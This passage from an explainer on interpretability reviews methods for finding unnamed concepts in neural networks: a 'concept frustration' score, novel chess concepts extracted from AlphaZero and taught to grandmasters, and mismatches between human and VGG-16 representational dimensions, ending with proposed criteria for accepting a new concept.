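A model may have thousands of directions that don't match any named concept, so it helps to know which to examine first. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini and colleagues look for directions that disrupt the expected relationship between two named concepts.

People who knew only the surface of the Earth might describe places by their distances from the North and South Poles. They would expect anyone who gets closer to one pole to get farther from the other. But a diver who heads towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both, which would make no sense to them because they have no concept of depth.

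Let *Z* be the similarity between two named concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to an unnamed direction. The three form a frustrated triple if

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁*S*₂),

or, equivalently, if the product of all three similarities is negative. In the example, the two distances oppose each other and both fall as depth increases, so all three similarities are negative. The term comes from the physics of magnets, where three neighbouring spins may be unable to satisfy all the couplings between them. Reversing a direction flips two of the three signs, so it doesn't matter which way round a method happens to recover a direction.

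Frustration is logically possible, because three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another all have negative pairwise similarities. But it violates the expectation that two concepts opposed to the same thing will resemble each other.

The test also needs a suitable measure of similarity. The ordinary cosine between two directions may reflect parts of the activations that have nothing to do with the answer, and many SAE features are irrelevant to any given task. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight directions by their effect on the answer. They train a small classifier to predict the answer directly from the activations. If *p* is its probability for an input and *g* is the gradient of its log-odds, the weighted product of two directions *q* and *d* is the average of

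*p*(1 − *p*)(*g* · *q*)(*g* · *d*)

over inputs with *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. Since *g* · *q* is the rate at which the log-odds change along *q*, two directions are similar if they push the answer the same way on the same inputs. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) gives the most weight to the inputs where the classifier is least certain.

Suppose three inputs have equal weight. A step along the first named concept changes their log-odds by 2, −1 and −1, a step along the second by −1, 2 and −1, and a step along the unnamed direction by −1, −1 and 2. Each pair of directions has a similarity of −3/6 = −0.5, so the triple is frustrated. The score for two named concepts is the largest value of |*S*₁*S*₂| among the directions that frustrate them. In this example, it is 0.25. The overall score is the average over all pairs of named concepts.

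With this weighting, the score cannot detect missing concepts in a linear classifier. A direction there has the same effect on every input, so every weighted similarity is 1 or −1, the product of the three is always positive, and the score is always zero.

### Tests of the frustration score

Parisini and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of two geometries, a round world and a flat one. Each simulation generated 8,000 places and mixed their distances from the poles and their depth into 64 noisy activations. The task was to determine whether each place was within a set distance of a fixed point. Only the two distances from the poles had labels. Greater depth shortened both distances in the round world and affected neither in the flat one. The weighted score averaged 0.198 in the round world and 0.126 in the flat one (*p* = 0.0054). The score based on ordinary cosines averaged 0.045 in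 the round world and 0.049 in the flat one, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.118).

The flat world scored well above zero even though nothing in it should cause frustration, so a single score means little without a comparison. The researchers chose the range from 0.2 to 0.8 because it separated the worlds best, though the other four ranges they tried showed a difference in the same direction.

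The simulated round world also differs from the story because its depth varies all the way from the surface to the centre. The two distances are perfectly opposed at any fixed depth, but across all depths their correlation is slightly positive, about 0.14 when calculated from the procedure that generated the data. The triple is therefore not frustrated if judged by plain correlations. The experiment shows that the weighted score can distinguish the two geometries, but not that it does so by detecting the intended pattern.

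The two distances also add up to π times the remaining radius, so together they determine the depth exactly. The named concepts therefore already contained the information about depth, although depth was not one of them. Someone comparing predictors could miss such a concept, because adding depth would not help a predictor that already made full use of the distances.

An unnamed concept can make a concept-based model better or worse, depending on how it correlates with the named ones. Suppose the right answer is the sign of *c* + *u*, where *c* is named, *u* is not, and both are Gaussian with variance one and correlation ρ. The best accuracy from *c* alone is

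½ + (1/π) arctan √[(1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ²)].

This is 75 percent if the two are independent, 83 percent if ρ is 0.5, and 67 percent if ρ is −0.5.

In 600 artificial datasets with many concepts, bottleneck accuracy averaged 69.9 percent when the unnamed concepts opposed the correlations among the named ones (frustration) and 71.8 percent when they reinforced them. Accuracy was 78.3 percent when the unnamed concepts were independent, so most of the drop from that level came from correlation of either kind. An unrestricted classifier was about 94 percent accurate in all three cases. The weighted score was highest under frustration, but the ideal classifier for these datasets is linear and would score zero in every case, so the differences must come from how the trained classifiers departed from the ideal.

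Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment are inversely correlated but the intensity of sentiment is positively correlated with both. The second was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, using three concepts: white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one CBM on the first two concepts and another on all three, and measured frustration between the first two.

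| | Sarcasm, two concepts | Sarcasm, three concepts | Birds, two concepts | Birds, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted frustration | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| Ordinary frustration | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0072 | 0.0070 |
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 80.5% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Adding the missing concept reduced weighted frustration in both tasks (*p* = 0.0488 for each) and left ordinary frustration about the same. The addition therefore changed how the model represented the two concepts it already had. The gains in accuracy were not statistically significant.

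These results give modest support for using the score to check a proposed concept. In the sarcasm task the median drop in frustration was only 0.003, so a few of the ten training runs produced most of the average drop. The researchers did not add an unrelated third concept for comparison, and they knew the missing concept in advance. Nobody has yet shown that the score can help people find a concept they didn't already have, although the SAE feature that most frustrates a pair is a reasonable place to start looking.

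### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. Probing for known concepts cannot reveal new ones, however. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the chess study described earlier, started from the program's choices instead:

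1. **Choose positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The concepts behind such moves probably developed late in training.
2. **Find a direction.** AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers compared the activations along the line it chose, *z*⁺, with those along clearly worse lines, *z*⁻. They looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. A vector of zeros meets these conditions as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.
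3. **Filter for teachability.** They found further positions that fitted each vector and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
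4. **Filter for novelty.** They rebuilt each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and again from those on human games. They kept a vector only if the first version was more accurate for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed both filters. The researchers concentrated on layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games. In one of these layers, activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while activations for the same number of positions from human games spanned 7,857. The AlphaZero positions were no more varied than the human positions, spanning 728 dimensions compared with 730.

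The novelty filter compares two collections of games, so it can't show that no player knows an idea. But it avoids judging novelty from a verbal description, which would be difficult because, as Schut and colleagues point out, any such description will resemble ideas people already have.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named a concept or said which puzzles shared one.

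| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined result rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One concept a grandmaster seems to have learned involves weakening the opponent's position well before exploiting it. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left the enemy king exposed, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept, the grandmaster found none before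 the lesson and two afterwards.

The gain averaged 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. They also acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers controlled for this in the student network by also training it on random positions, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. A second group who studied random AlphaZero solutions would show how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

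A failure to learn a concept is just as hard to interpret. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space while behind in material, then missed the move in a later puzzle about the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples, but four puzzles are too few to tell which.

### Familiar names for unfamiliar factors

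A factor can also look familiar when it is not. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and the image classifier VGG-16 pick the odd one out of three pictures of objects. The paper used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. To get the network's choices, it took 20 million sets of three pictures, found the two in each set with the most similar activations near the network's output, and counted the third as the odd one out.

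They then described each object by its non-negative values on a small set of dimensions, and these values together predicted the choices. This took 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly visual (such as "round"), mainly semantic (such as "food"), a mixture of both, or unclear.

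The human dimensions were mostly semantic, with only a few mixed, while the network's were mostly visual or mixed. Four other networks also relied more on visual or mixed dimensions than people did, and the pattern was similar when text embeddings were used in place of the experts. Five of the 68 human dimensions (7.35 percent) and six of the network's 70 (8.57 percent) were unclear. The gap was wider when dimensions were weighted by importance, at 3.83 percent for people and 8.02 percent for the network, according to the study's 2024 preprint.

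These figures do not measure how much of the network is beyond human understanding, because the 70 dimensions captured 84 percent of the variance in the network's similarities and nobody rated the rest. The method is also designed to find sparse, non-negative dimensions because these tend to be easy to interpret.

The dimensions that seemed clear were a bigger problem, because they matched the human dimensions only approximately. Mahner and colleagues tested the network's dimensions with heat maps of the image regions that drove them, with generated images that maximised them, and by altering the colour, shape and background of pictures. The results largely agreed with the dimensions' names. But when comparing them directly with the human dimensions, the preprint describes network dimensions for "animal" and "string" that resembled the human ones but also covered other objects. Overall, the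 human and network similarities correlated at 0.55.

The earlier tests did not detect this because they showed only that the named property raises a dimension's value, not whether other properties also raise it. Finding a mismatch requires examples where the dimension's value does not fit its name, such as animals with a low "animal" value and other objects with a high one.

Comparing models can help to predict which unnamed factors people will understand. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that among 162 models, dimensions that reappeared in many models were easier for people to interpret than those specific to one model, which related more to low-level visual properties. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions was only modestly better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices, with 42 percent accuracy compared with 37 percent for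 the other half and 33 percent for guessing.

### What counts as understanding a new concept

People might show that they understand a new concept by naming it, predicting it or using it. Naming is the weakest evidence, since "animal" seemed a good name for a dimension but did not fit it. Naming isn't necessary either, because the grandmasters improved without being given any names.

A better test is whether people who have studied some examples can predict how strongly the factor is present in new ones, including near misses chosen to separate it from the closest familiar concept. Someone who has only learned "animal" will be wrong about animals that score low on the network's dimension and other objects that score high.

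Asking people to use a concept is the most demanding test, because they have to recognise when it applies and act on it. They can recognise it without acting on it. Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but played another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. Performance can also improve for reasons other than learning the concept, such as a general readiness to try strange moves.

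A reasonable standard for accepting a new concept would therefore have three parts:

- People who learn from its examples predict it on new inputs better than people who study the same number of random examples from the same model.
- When someone changes the factor inside the model, the answer changes in the way those people expect.
- Known concepts, alone or in combination, do not predict the factor equally well.

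The chess study only partly meets the first condition because it had no control group. For the second, the researchers checked that strengthening the vectors for known concepts helped AlphaZero solve matching puzzles, but the grandmasters did not predict the effects of changing the vectors for new concepts. The novelty filter is relevant to the third, although it compares a vector with human games rather than with a list of named concepts. Schut and colleagues also mapped how the new concepts relate to known ones, and the concept behind the bishop move was positively linked to "space", the amount of the board a player controls. Such links help describe a factor, but "space" would be a misleading name for this one. Until a factor meets these conditions, a neutral label such as a number is safer than a familiar word, because readers will assume the word has its usual meaning.
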